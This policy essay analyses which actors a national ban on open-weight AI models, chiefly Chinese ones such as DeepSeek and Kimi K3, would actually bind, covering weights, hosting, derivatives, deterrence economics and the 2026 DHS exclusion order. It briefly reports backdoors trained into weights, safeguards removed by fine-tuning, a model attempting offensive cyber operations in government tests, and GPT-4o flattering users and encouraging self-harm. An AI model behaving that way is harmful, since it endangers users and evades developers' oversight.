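# Who Is Actually Constrained by a National Ban on Open-Weight AI Models

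## What a ban on model weights can forbid, and whom it can reach

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes the trained system online as a file that anyone may download and run. The strongest of these models now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. American firms have adopted them because they are cheap and nearly as good as what OpenAI or Anthropic sell. Some governments would like to stop this. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that US officials considered steps amounting to a ban in 2025, and did so again when Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

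A national ban on open-weight models binds only people who live or do business under the law of the country that imposes it. Copies of the weights are stored on machines all over the world, and many of the machines' owners are subject to another country's laws. The ban's effect depends on who changes their behavior because of it, and on whether those people were causing the harm it was meant to prevent.

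### Weights, hosts and derivatives

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model produces useful output. Running the model means using those weights in a long series of calculations on a text. Anyone with a file of the weights and enough computing power can do this without the developer's permission or knowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of how much access developers give to their models, from none outside the company, through chat applications and programming interfaces (APIs), to weights that anyone can download. When people use a model through an application or an API, it stays on machines the developer controls, so the developer can monitor requests, refuse them or cut a customer off. The developer loses these controls over any copy that someone downloads.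 Open-weight is also different from open source, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Most developers keep their training code and data to themselves, and some attach conditions to the weights. For example, *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies Moonshot AI's weights, puts the model under the company's own licence.

Someone who wants to use such a model can go to the developer's own service, which sends every prompt to the developer. They can go to a host, a company that stores weights for download or runs the model for customers on its own machines. Or they can self-host, which means running the weights on machines they own or rent. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*, the American company Hugging Face, the best-known store of open weights, self-hosted the Chinese model GLM 5.2 in 2026 to investigate a break-in.

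People also make derivatives of the models they download. They train a model further on their own data (fine-tuning), compress it to fit smaller machines, or merge it with another, and often publish the result under a new name. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly make derivatives instead of only using the originals. A ban that lists models by name will miss most derivatives. Extending it to "anything derived from" a listed model would require companies to know each model's ancestry, which may be unrecorded. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, makes it even less clear what counts as derived, since the new model contains none of the old one's weights.

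### Why nobody can recall a published file

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, which removed the faulty one for everybody. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If that model had turned out to have the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have made them do so.

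Hosts can still take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues call removal from the large platforms a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removal does not stop a motivated person, who needs only one surviving copy. The file's size is not much of an obstacle either. The Kimi K3 file is about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk and takes about three and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second line.

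The timing of a ban has some importance. A state with power over the developer can keep the weights from getting out, but once they are released, it can only make copies harder to find and riskier to use for people within its reach.

### Five acts a state can forbid

"Banning a model" may mean forbidding any of several acts, and different people perform them.

Developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone who makes a derivative can upload that too. Only a state with power over the developer can forbid the first release. For the Chinese models that state is China, and Lawfare notes emerging reports that the Chinese government is considering export controls on new open-weight models. An American ban on publishing would apply to American developers and American makers of derivatives, but Moonshot AI could still upload its models from Beijing.

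Fairly few companies host models, and they have offices, bank accounts and public catalogues. In 2025 the Trump administration considered a draft order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

Buying covers paid access to a model and products that contain one. Government agencies and companies do most of the buying, and they leave contracts and invoices. Two American instruments affect such dealings. The Entity List names foreign parties to whom nobody may export controlled American goods and technology without a licence, and the ICTS rules let the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in information technology supplied from countries named as adversaries. A ban only on buying would not cover free downloads, because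 they involve no purchase.

Using a model means running it or sending it prompts, and anyone can do that, including an employee whose employer has forbidden it. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. Company rules, not criminal law, prohibited those tools, and the figure includes organisations that only suspected use. Still, the survey is a reason not to treat a company and its staff as a single actor.

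Britain has banned the possession of some software, meaning having the file on a disk. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images, as Casper and colleagues report, and Parliament responded with section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026. The section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing made or adapted for creating such images. The official text marked it as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. The offence covers only tools adapted to one criminal purpose, for which hardly anyone has a lawful use. A ban on general-purpose models would reach the many people who keep them on their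 disks to write code. Finding files on private machines is also intrusive. The same Act lets border officers make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse images.

The people who perform these acts fall roughly into five groups: companies that buy and use models, hosts, researchers (including security teams), criminals, and foreign states. Members of the same group can differ widely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) separates malicious users by skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and patience, and a bored teenager and a professional gang differ on all six. Infrastructure and money matter most here because they determine whether someone can do without a host.

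### Who needs a host

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. The memory needed in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI published most of them at 4 bits each. One B300, a recent Nvidia accelerator, has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory, according to the guide to the chip from vLLM (2026), a project that makes free software for running models. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family, has 27 billion parameters.

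| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | 5 accelerators of 288 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 8 | 2,800 GB | 10 accelerators of 288 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 13.5 GB | one desktop graphics card of 16 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8 | 27 GB | one desktop graphics card of 32 GB |

These figures are minimums. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the actual Kimi K3 file at 1,561 GB. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains that the file is larger because Moonshot AI left the attention layers and some other parts at higher precision. Holding the file takes six accelerators, and the machine needs more memory for the text it is working on. Accelerators usually come eight to a machine. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits on one machine of eight B300s and needs at least sixteen of the earlier B200s. Moonshot AI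 recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving many users at once.

Kimi K3's design reduces the calculation needed to run the model but does little to reduce the memory needed. The model consists largely of 896 "experts", blocks of weights, only 16 of which are used for any given token (a word or fragment of a word), so about 104 billion parameters are active at a time. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to be readily available.

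Renting a machine with eight B300s from Runpod, another cloud company, costs about $72 an hour, or some $630,000 for a year of continuous use. Moonshot AI's own service charges $15 per million tokens of output, so $72 would buy 4.8 million tokens. Only a customer who needs about that much output every hour, or who has strong reasons to keep data in-house, would choose the machine. Most small firms and university groups will want a host to run Kimi K3 for them, which a ban on hosting would prevent. A large company or a state can buy the hardware. A gang with money can rent it by the hour, under a false name or in a country without the ban, though this leaves an account and a payment that could be found.

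None of this applies to Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a good gaming computer with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, where no cloud company can see it being used. It is not necessarily much worse than Kimi K3, either. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested AI agents on the work of security analysts, and one part asked them to find a threat report relevant to a given attack and explain the choice. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.93 on that part and Kimi K3 scored 0.86. The result covers one kind of research over 50 tasks, with other AI models as judges, so it hardly shows that the smaller model is better in general, but it does show that a model no host rule can reach is good enough for some jobs.

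### When does an actor obey?

The economist Gary Becker proposed a way of thinking about this in 1968. In Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted in 1974, a person commits an offence if the utility they expect from it exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. Some people become criminals, on this account, because "their benefits and costs differ" from other people's, and not because they want different things. Write *Y* for the income from the offence, *f* for the punishment expressed in money, *p* for the probability of conviction and *U* for the usefulness of money to the person. The expected utility of the offence is then

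*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*).

For someone who is indifferent to risk this reduces to *Y* − *pf*. Now let the offence be the use of a restricted model, and let the lawful alternative be the best substitute, meaning the best model or tool the actor can still use without it. Call the difference in what the two are worth *V*. The actor obeys when

*p* × *f* > *V*,

that is, when the chance of being caught times the penalty exceeds what the restricted model is worth over its best substitute.

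In an example with invented numbers, a listed company could save $3 million a year by using a restricted Chinese model instead of the next best alternative. It has auditors, cloud bills and hundreds of employees who might reveal the violation, so the chance of detection is 30% a year. If it were caught, fines, lost contracts and legal fees would come to $100 million. The expected penalty is therefore $30 million a year, ten times the saving, so the company obeys. Breaking the ban would pay off only if the chance of detection fell below 3% a year.

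Suppose a fraud gang earns $200,000 a year more with the restricted model than with its best substitute. The police have perhaps a 1% chance of catching the gang and proving which model it ran. The gang already risks a sentence for fraud, so the ban deters it only by the extra penalty for the model offence, say the equivalent of $500,000. The expected extra penalty is then $5,000, so the gang keeps using the model. Making the penalty ten times larger would raise the expected penalty to $50,000, still far less than the $200,000 gain.

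Harsher sentences are a poor remedy if, as Becker argued, offenders like risk. He showed that raising the probability of conviction deters such people more than raising the punishment by the same percentage, and he cited estimates for seven American felonies in which probability usually had the larger effect. Those estimates covered crimes such as robbery and burglary in the 1960s and may not apply to software. But the probability of conviction for keeping a file on a private disk is very low and hard to raise.

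The same arithmetic explains over-compliance, which means giving up more than the rule demands. Suppose the company also uses a derivative worth $2 million a year, and its lawyers see a one-in-five chance that the ban covers it. A fifth of $30 million is $6 million, which is more than the derivative is worth, so the company drops it even though it is probably legal. Hosts have even more reason for caution because they have to advertise what they offer, so detection is close to certain.

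The formula fits researchers and foreign states less well. Many researchers would obey a ban even if they could safely ignore it, out of respect for the law or because their university requires them to. Becker allowed for this with a separate term for a person's willingness to break the law. For a foreign state, *p* is practically zero because no domestic court can convict it, so the only way to constrain it is to withhold something it needs.

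The available substitute affects both whether people obey a ban and how much good their obedience does. Suppose a model outside the ban improves until the gang's advantage from using the restricted one shrinks to $4,000. The expected penalty of $5,000 now exceeds that advantage, so the gang obeys the ban by switching models and continues to defraud people at almost the same profit.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, measures this gap for hacking. The institutes tested models on a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before it, and step 28.5 for the best American models. An attacker who lost Kimi K3 and fell back on GLM-5.2 would lose some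 capability but keep much of it. The American models are a worse substitute for attackers than their score suggests, since the testers switched off safeguards that the public versions have. The ranking will also change. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the British institute's finding that recent open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

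### The risks a ban might aim at

A ban reduces a risk only to the extent that it changes the behavior of the actors who pose it. Supporters of restrictions have at least six risks in mind, and not all of them come from the same actors.

- Data sent abroad: prompts and documents reach the developer's servers when people use its application or API. Self-hosting keeps them in-house, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out, so the carriers are companies and employees who use the Chinese service, and not everyone who holds the file.
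- Hidden flaws and backdoors: a developer, or anyone who modified the weights along the way, can train in harmful behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Whoever builds on the model inherits it, and self-hosting is no protection.
- Political slant: a model can repeat its developer's or its government's line to users who do not notice. Representative Ro Khanna raised the danger of manipulated content and propaganda in a letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026).
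- Commercial dependence: firms build products on a model whose next version a foreign company or government may withhold. American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models was the subject of Senator Tom Cotton's letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2026).
- Criminal misuse: anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away, and sometimes there is little to remove. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations in the British and American tests.
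- A rival state's capability: Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* argues that the threat to American security and the economy grows with the models' capabilities and with their adoption by businesses worldwide. Chinese developers and the Chinese state carry this one. An American ban costs them American users, and leaves them their engineers, their chips and every customer elsewhere.

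## Government agencies and their suppliers: the 2026 US order against DeepSeek

In an order dated 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) banned federal civilian agencies from buying or keeping DeepSeek's products. It disclosed the order only in October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). Agencies are easy to bind because they keep records of their software and gain little by defying the government. Their suppliers are harder to bind because an open-weight model can enter a product several companies away from the agency that uses it. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

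### What agencies must stop buying and remove

Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of a 2017 DHS directive against Kaspersky's antivirus software, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that people inside or outside the government refer a supplier to the council, which reviews public and non-public information. The council can recommend exclusion, which stops new purchases, or removal, which takes existing products out of government systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense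 for the armed forces and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) sets out the order that DHS published in the Federal Register on 20 October. Agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They must also remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The removal requirement matters most for open weights, because an agency can download them free without making a purchase.

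An agency that wants to keep a product can ask for an exception in writing within 60 days. It needs a "compelling justification", such as damage to a mission-critical function, and it can propose other ways of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a part of DHS, approves or refuses the request. Bot Mutiny notes that DHS did not explain which date the 60 days run from. If they run from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order was published. If they run from publication, they end on 19 December. The Commerce Department's institute for testing AI models, which assessed Kimi K3 in 2026, could plausibly apply. To test DeepSeek's next model on its own machines, it would have to put the weights on a civilian agency's systems, which the order appears to forbid.

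DHS excluded national security systems and systems for "sensitive compartmented information", a class of intelligence with its own access controls, because other officials issue the orders for those. DeepSeek may also be restricted there, because Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that a law of December 2025 already targeted its use in the intelligence agencies' national security systems. Farrell (2026) reports in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* that the Commerce Department had already banned DeepSeek from government devices in 2025 and that the Navy had told its members not to use the model. The order probably changed little in the Commerce Department, at least.

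### From the agency to its suppliers

The order reaches contractors through a standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023). The clause bars a contractor from providing a product covered by an applicable order, or using one "as part of the performance of the contract". In its basic form, it applies the defence secretary's orders to contracts awarded by a Pentagon office and DHS orders to all others. It therefore requires a company that sells to the Department of Agriculture to give up DeepSeek, but not a company that sells only to the Pentagon. It does not govern what either company does outside its federal work.

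Contractors must check SAM.gov, the government's website for suppliers, at least once every three months for new orders. If a contractor finds one that could affect its supplies, it must make a "reasonable inquiry", which means looking for any information it already has about the product or its maker. It doesn't need to conduct an audit. If the inquiry or a subcontractor's warning reveals a forbidden product, the contractor has three business days to report the contract, the product and the vendor. Within ten more business days, it must describe what it did to prevent this and what it will do in future.

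A contractor may have to report the product before it has to stop using it. An order that appears after the government has asked for bids binds a contract only once the government amends the bid request or modifies the contract, but the contractor must still inquire and report in the meantime. Contracts that several agencies share are stricter, since the contractor must remove the product promptly once the contracting officer gives notice. Some older contracts lacked the clause. Under the rule that introduced it, in the Federal Register (2023), contracting officers had to add it whenever they extended one of those contracts. The clause's number may change because the government is rewriting its purchasing rules. In the version DHS has adopted, the same prohibition is at FAR 40.202(e).

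Suppose a contractor runs a helpdesk for a civilian agency and buys call-summarising software from a vendor. The vendor built the software on a model from Hugging Face, which a start-up had made by training DeepSeek's weights further. The contractor must put the clause into all its subcontracts, even those for ordinary commercial products, so the vendor has to report what it knows. But the start-up only posted the model online for free download, so it has no contract that could include the clause. If the start-up did not mention DeepSeek on the model's page, the vendor may possess no information that reveals the connection. Both companies can then make their reasonable inquiry in good faith and leave the model in place.

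The first order under the 2018 act was simpler to follow. The Director of National Intelligence issued it against Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup software. It took effect on 11 July 2025 and appeared on SAM.gov on 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). A contractor searching the site during those 69 days would not have found it. The DeepSeek order was published 88 days after its date. The SAM.gov entry for Acronis, which Mondaq's *Off the Supply Chain* reproduces, excludes the company and its affiliates from the intelligence agencies' purchases and requires the removal of articles "provided by Acronis". A contractor can check for those using its invoices and a list of installed programs.

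Even so, the Acronis order left contractors "to speculate what constitutes prohibited 'use'", as the National Law Review put it. For example, a firm might use Acronis to back up its own office laptops, on which it writes its reports to the government. Suppliers have the same question about DeepSeek and also have to work out which products count as DeepSeek's.

### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

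DHS did not define this phrase, so an "implementation" might be a running copy of the model, the weights or the software around them. Three products show how much the choice of meaning matters.

A chatbot that sends every question to DeepSeek's API falls under the order on any of these readings, because it contains a DeepSeek service. It is also the easiest case to find, because the vendor has a bill from DeepSeek and the agency's network has a record of traffic to DeepSeek's servers. DHS encourages agencies to monitor incoming and outgoing traffic until they finish removing DeepSeek's products.

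A self-hosted copy of DeepSeek's original weights sends nothing to China. But DeepSeek made it, so the duty to remove DeepSeek's products almost certainly applies to it, whether it runs on the agency's machines or a cloud contractor's. Network monitoring would miss it, but an administrator who looked through the installed files would probably see DeepSeek's name.

A renamed derivative, like the start-up's model above, has no traffic, invoice or name that reveals its origin. The order probably still covers it, because most people would agree that its maker developed it using DeepSeek. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls such third-party products a major tracking challenge.

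The wording could even cover any product developed using DeepSeek, such as a payroll program that DeepSeek partly wrote or a new model distilled from it. If DHS meant to include such products, few software companies could be confident that they comply. The narrower reading is more plausible, but suppliers cannot rely on the courts to adopt it. A federal appeals court recently read the same act broadly in backing the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

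The reasons DHS gave fit the chatbot much better than the other two products.

| Reason DHS gave | DeepSeek's app or servers | Self-hosted copy | Renamed derivative, self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities can get access to company servers in China | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal data and may let it track the user | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
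| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Applies to the app | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Applies | Applies | Applies, unless further training removed the flaw |

Only the last reason still applies when an agency hosts the model itself, and DHS stated it only as a possibility. The NowSecure research that Bot Mutiny describes in the order's footnotes concerned the iPhone app, not the weights. The possibility of a backdoor still gave DHS some reason to go beyond the app. As a result, an agency running the model on an isolated machine has to give it up, just like an agency whose staff type case files into DeepSeek's website. Self-hosting would be an obvious safeguard to offer in a request for an exception, though it does not address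 the concern about the weights.

Some objections to DeepSeek concern the model's behavior wherever it runs. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* reports that the governor cited studies that found the model easy to jailbreak and poor at blocking harmful prompts. Farrell reports that New York State mentioned censorship. Neither objection appears among the risks that Bot Mutiny lists from the federal order. DHS also did not cite the accusation three US security agencies made in September that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had distilled American models.

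By removing DeepSeek software from agency systems, the order should reduce the flow of federal data to China. The order does not cover personal use, as Udinmwen notes, so employees can still paste a document into DeepSeek on their own phones, though confidentiality rules may forbid it.

### Have private companies followed?

The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts think the ban could influence which models software firms, cloud providers and other businesses choose. Li (2026), in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill*, presents the cost to American start-ups as a fact, but the article appeared in *Beijing Review*, a Chinese state magazine with an interest in that conclusion. Neither headline is evidence that a particular company gave up a model. Bot Mutiny and Farrell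 do not name such a company either, but both wrote within about two days of the order's disclosure, when few companies would have had time to react.

The prediction is reasonable for companies that sell the same software to agencies and private customers. Suppose a vendor saves $400,000 a year by using DeepSeek for its private customers, and maintaining a separate government version would cost $500,000 a year (both numbers are invented). If the federal contracts are worth keeping, the cheapest option is to drop DeepSeek for everyone. This is over-compliance, because the order doesn't require it for private customers, and it can happen even when the vendor understands the law. If the saving were $2 million a year, the vendor would maintain two versions. A company with no federal customers doesn't face this choice. So if the order is having an effect of its own, use of DeepSeek should fall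 earlier and considerably more among federal suppliers than among other firms.

### State devices and defence contracts

Several states had banned DeepSeek from their own equipment well before DHS did. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia. Virginia's Executive Order 46, signed on 11 February 2025, forbids employees and contract staff to download or use DeepSeek's AI on state devices, and forbids anyone to use it over the state's wireless networks. A visitor who uses DeepSeek on a state office's guest Wi-Fi breaks the rule, but can comply by switching to mobile data. Bills pending in Georgia and Kansas in February 2025 proposed device bans that would also cover other Chinese models.

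A US Senate bill would write a federal ban into statute, in narrower terms than the DHS order. CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* describes it as covering the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns. That wording covers using the chatbot through DeepSeek's servers, but it is unclear whether it covers a self-hosted copy, and it probably doesn't cover a derivative made by someone else.

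The Pentagon has a broader tool, a list of "Chinese military companies" from which its contracting officers may not freely buy, but the list currently has a large gap for AI models. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, sued over its place on the list. In July, after a court order in that case, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) told contracting officers not to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company on the basis of its listing. The DHS order is directed only at DeepSeek, so a civilian contractor could replace DeepSeek with Qwen, send its prompts to Alibaba's own service and still comply with the order.

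## Proposals to keep American companies off Chinese models

Under the DHS order, an American company with no federal customers can still use DeepSeek or any other Chinese model. Some officials and members of Congress have wanted to change that since early 2025, and the release of Kimi K3 gave them another reason. Moonshot AI announced the model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. K3 was expensive for a Chinese model, at $15 per million output tokens compared with $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, though Anthropic's comparable model, Fable, cost $50 (Fortune, 2026). But K3 performed closer to the best American models than earlier open models had, so more companies had reason to consider switching.

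### What the government had adopted by December 2026

Officials had already drafted much of what a wider ban would require. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, and it circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber director considered a public warning. Axios reports that officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these plans, along with the draft order on hosts' liability. By July 2026 some of the opponents, such as the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left, and supporters of restrictions had more influence.

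So far these proposals have achieved less than the summer's headlines suggested. According to Axios, the White House's framework for advanced AI, settled in early August, states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had listed no Chinese developer over distillation. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from 20 November, reports that officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against Chinese AI companies. That is accurate only for private use, since Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which develops the GLM models, was on the Entity List and DHS had acted against DeepSeek. Every restriction that Congress has enacted works through the government's own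 purchasing, as Sharma points out in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026).

| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of DeepSeek from federal civilian systems | Agencies and their contractors | In force |
| Removal of DeepSeek from Pentagon systems | The Department of Defense | Enacted in December 2025 |
| Entity Listing of Zhipu | Anyone exporting controlled goods or technology to Zhipu | In force |
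| Entity Listing of DeepSeek | Anyone exporting to DeepSeek | Prepared, then held back |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Pentagon and its suppliers | Pending |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and firms that sell them software | Introduced on 1 October |
| ICTS rule against hosting | Hosts and firms that pass requests to Chinese APIs | Dropped in 2025, under discussion again |
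| Emergency sanctions on developers | Anyone under US law who deals with the developer | Threatened in July |
| Senator Hawley's import ban | Anyone bringing Chinese AI into the country | Not enacted |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Companies that use them | Under discussion in November |

The two pending purchasing bills would reach further into private software than the DeepSeek order does. Section 1651 covers models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Zhou notes that it also covers models "substantially derived" from theirs by fine-tuning, merging or distillation, which could include American models. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Whether Inkling counts as a derivative would depend on how the Pentagon interprets "substantially".

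### How much American companies use these models

Open-weight models are free to download, so nobody can count their users precisely. The most widely quoted figures come from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published on 20 November 2026. The report's figures, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), show that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository of open models over the preceding year. AsiaOne reports that Chinese models took the first three places in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many models. The Atlantic Council describes a survey of start-up founders in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products. Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging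 Face in *Two Loops*, a paper for a congressional commission on China.

| Figure | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 41% of downloads | Copies taken from one repository | Whether anyone ran them, how heavily, and in which country |
| Top three on OpenRouter | Tokens passing through one marketplace | Self-hosting, and direct contracts with companies such as OpenAI |
| Nearly half of founders | Start-ups using open weights from any country | The share of those models that is Chinese, and all large companies |
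| 100,000 Qwen derivatives | Versions that people chose to publish | Private versions, and whether anyone uses the public ones |

None of the four gives the share of American companies that use a Chinese model. Download counts don't show how many companies use a model, because one download can serve millions of customers and an engineer may download ten models and keep none. Spending figures would be even less useful. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

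Airbnb, one of the committees' three case studies, uses customised Qwen models on American servers. One runs an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", which may well be true, since the company also uses AI for many other tasks.

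DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. The total could be as low as $125,000, so DoorDash uses a wide range of Chinese models but does not necessarily spend much on them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a Moonshot AI model, which became public only because an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Some users of Chinese models have little sympathy with Beijing's aims. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, uses a retrained Qwen, and Reuters found an Alibaba model behind a US government website for searching proposed regulations.

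### Rules against hosting

The ICTS rules are the most direct way to restrict companies that host Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two forms a rule could take. The Commerce Department could name one developer and prohibit its products because a hostile government has power over it, as it did with the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. Or it could define a category of technology and prohibit products in it from companies under Chinese jurisdiction, as it did for internet-connected cars in January 2025. Either version could forbid American firms to host Chinese models or route requests to Chinese APIs. Naming a developer is simpler, but the rule probably wouldn't cover an American start-up's derivative of that developer's model. A category rule would have to specify how much retraining makes a Chinese model American.

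"Hosting" also needs a definition. A cloud company that sells a ready-made Qwen service is plainly a host. But if Airbnb rents a machine from a cloud company and runs its own version of Qwen on it, the cloud company may not know which model is running. If the rule covered only ready-made services, Airbnb might have to change very little, and a company with its own data centre would have to change nothing.

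Kimi K3 is easier to restrict than earlier open models because its licence requires large hosts to sign a contract with its developer, Moonshot AI. The licence defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to a model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company in that business must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. Interconnected notes that almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds this threshold.

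Most other users need no contract. For example, a travel site that builds a K3 assistant into its own booking page is not providing Model as a Service under the licence, so it needs no permission. If the product earns more than $20 million a month or has more than 100 million monthly users, the site must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". A bank that uses K3 only to summarise its internal documents does not need an agreement with Moonshot AI or have to display the name.

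Interconnected explains why the contract matters legally. A host that downloads a free file without dealing with the developer can argue that there is no transaction for the ICTS rules to prohibit. It can hardly argue this if it has signed an agreement to share its revenue with the developer.

Moonshot AI was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for as much as 30% of their revenue from its Kimi K3 model, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, but the talks had produced no agreement. Databricks, an American data company, already offers Kimi models under its own terms of use. A ban on hosting would rule out such deals in the United States.

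### Entity Listing and emergency sanctions

Axios reports that adding Chinese labs to the Entity List "would effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". Tom's Hardware also expects a listing of DeepSeek to affect American users. *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*, in Just Security, calls this "the puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports". The Just Security article is right about the law, because the list restricts what people may send to a listed company, and someone who downloads Moonshot AI's K3 from Hugging Face sends the company nothing.

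Zhipu is already on the list, and its listing did not cut Americans off from its models. Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2 in 2026 and said so in its public account of the break-in. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have built Zhipu models into their products.

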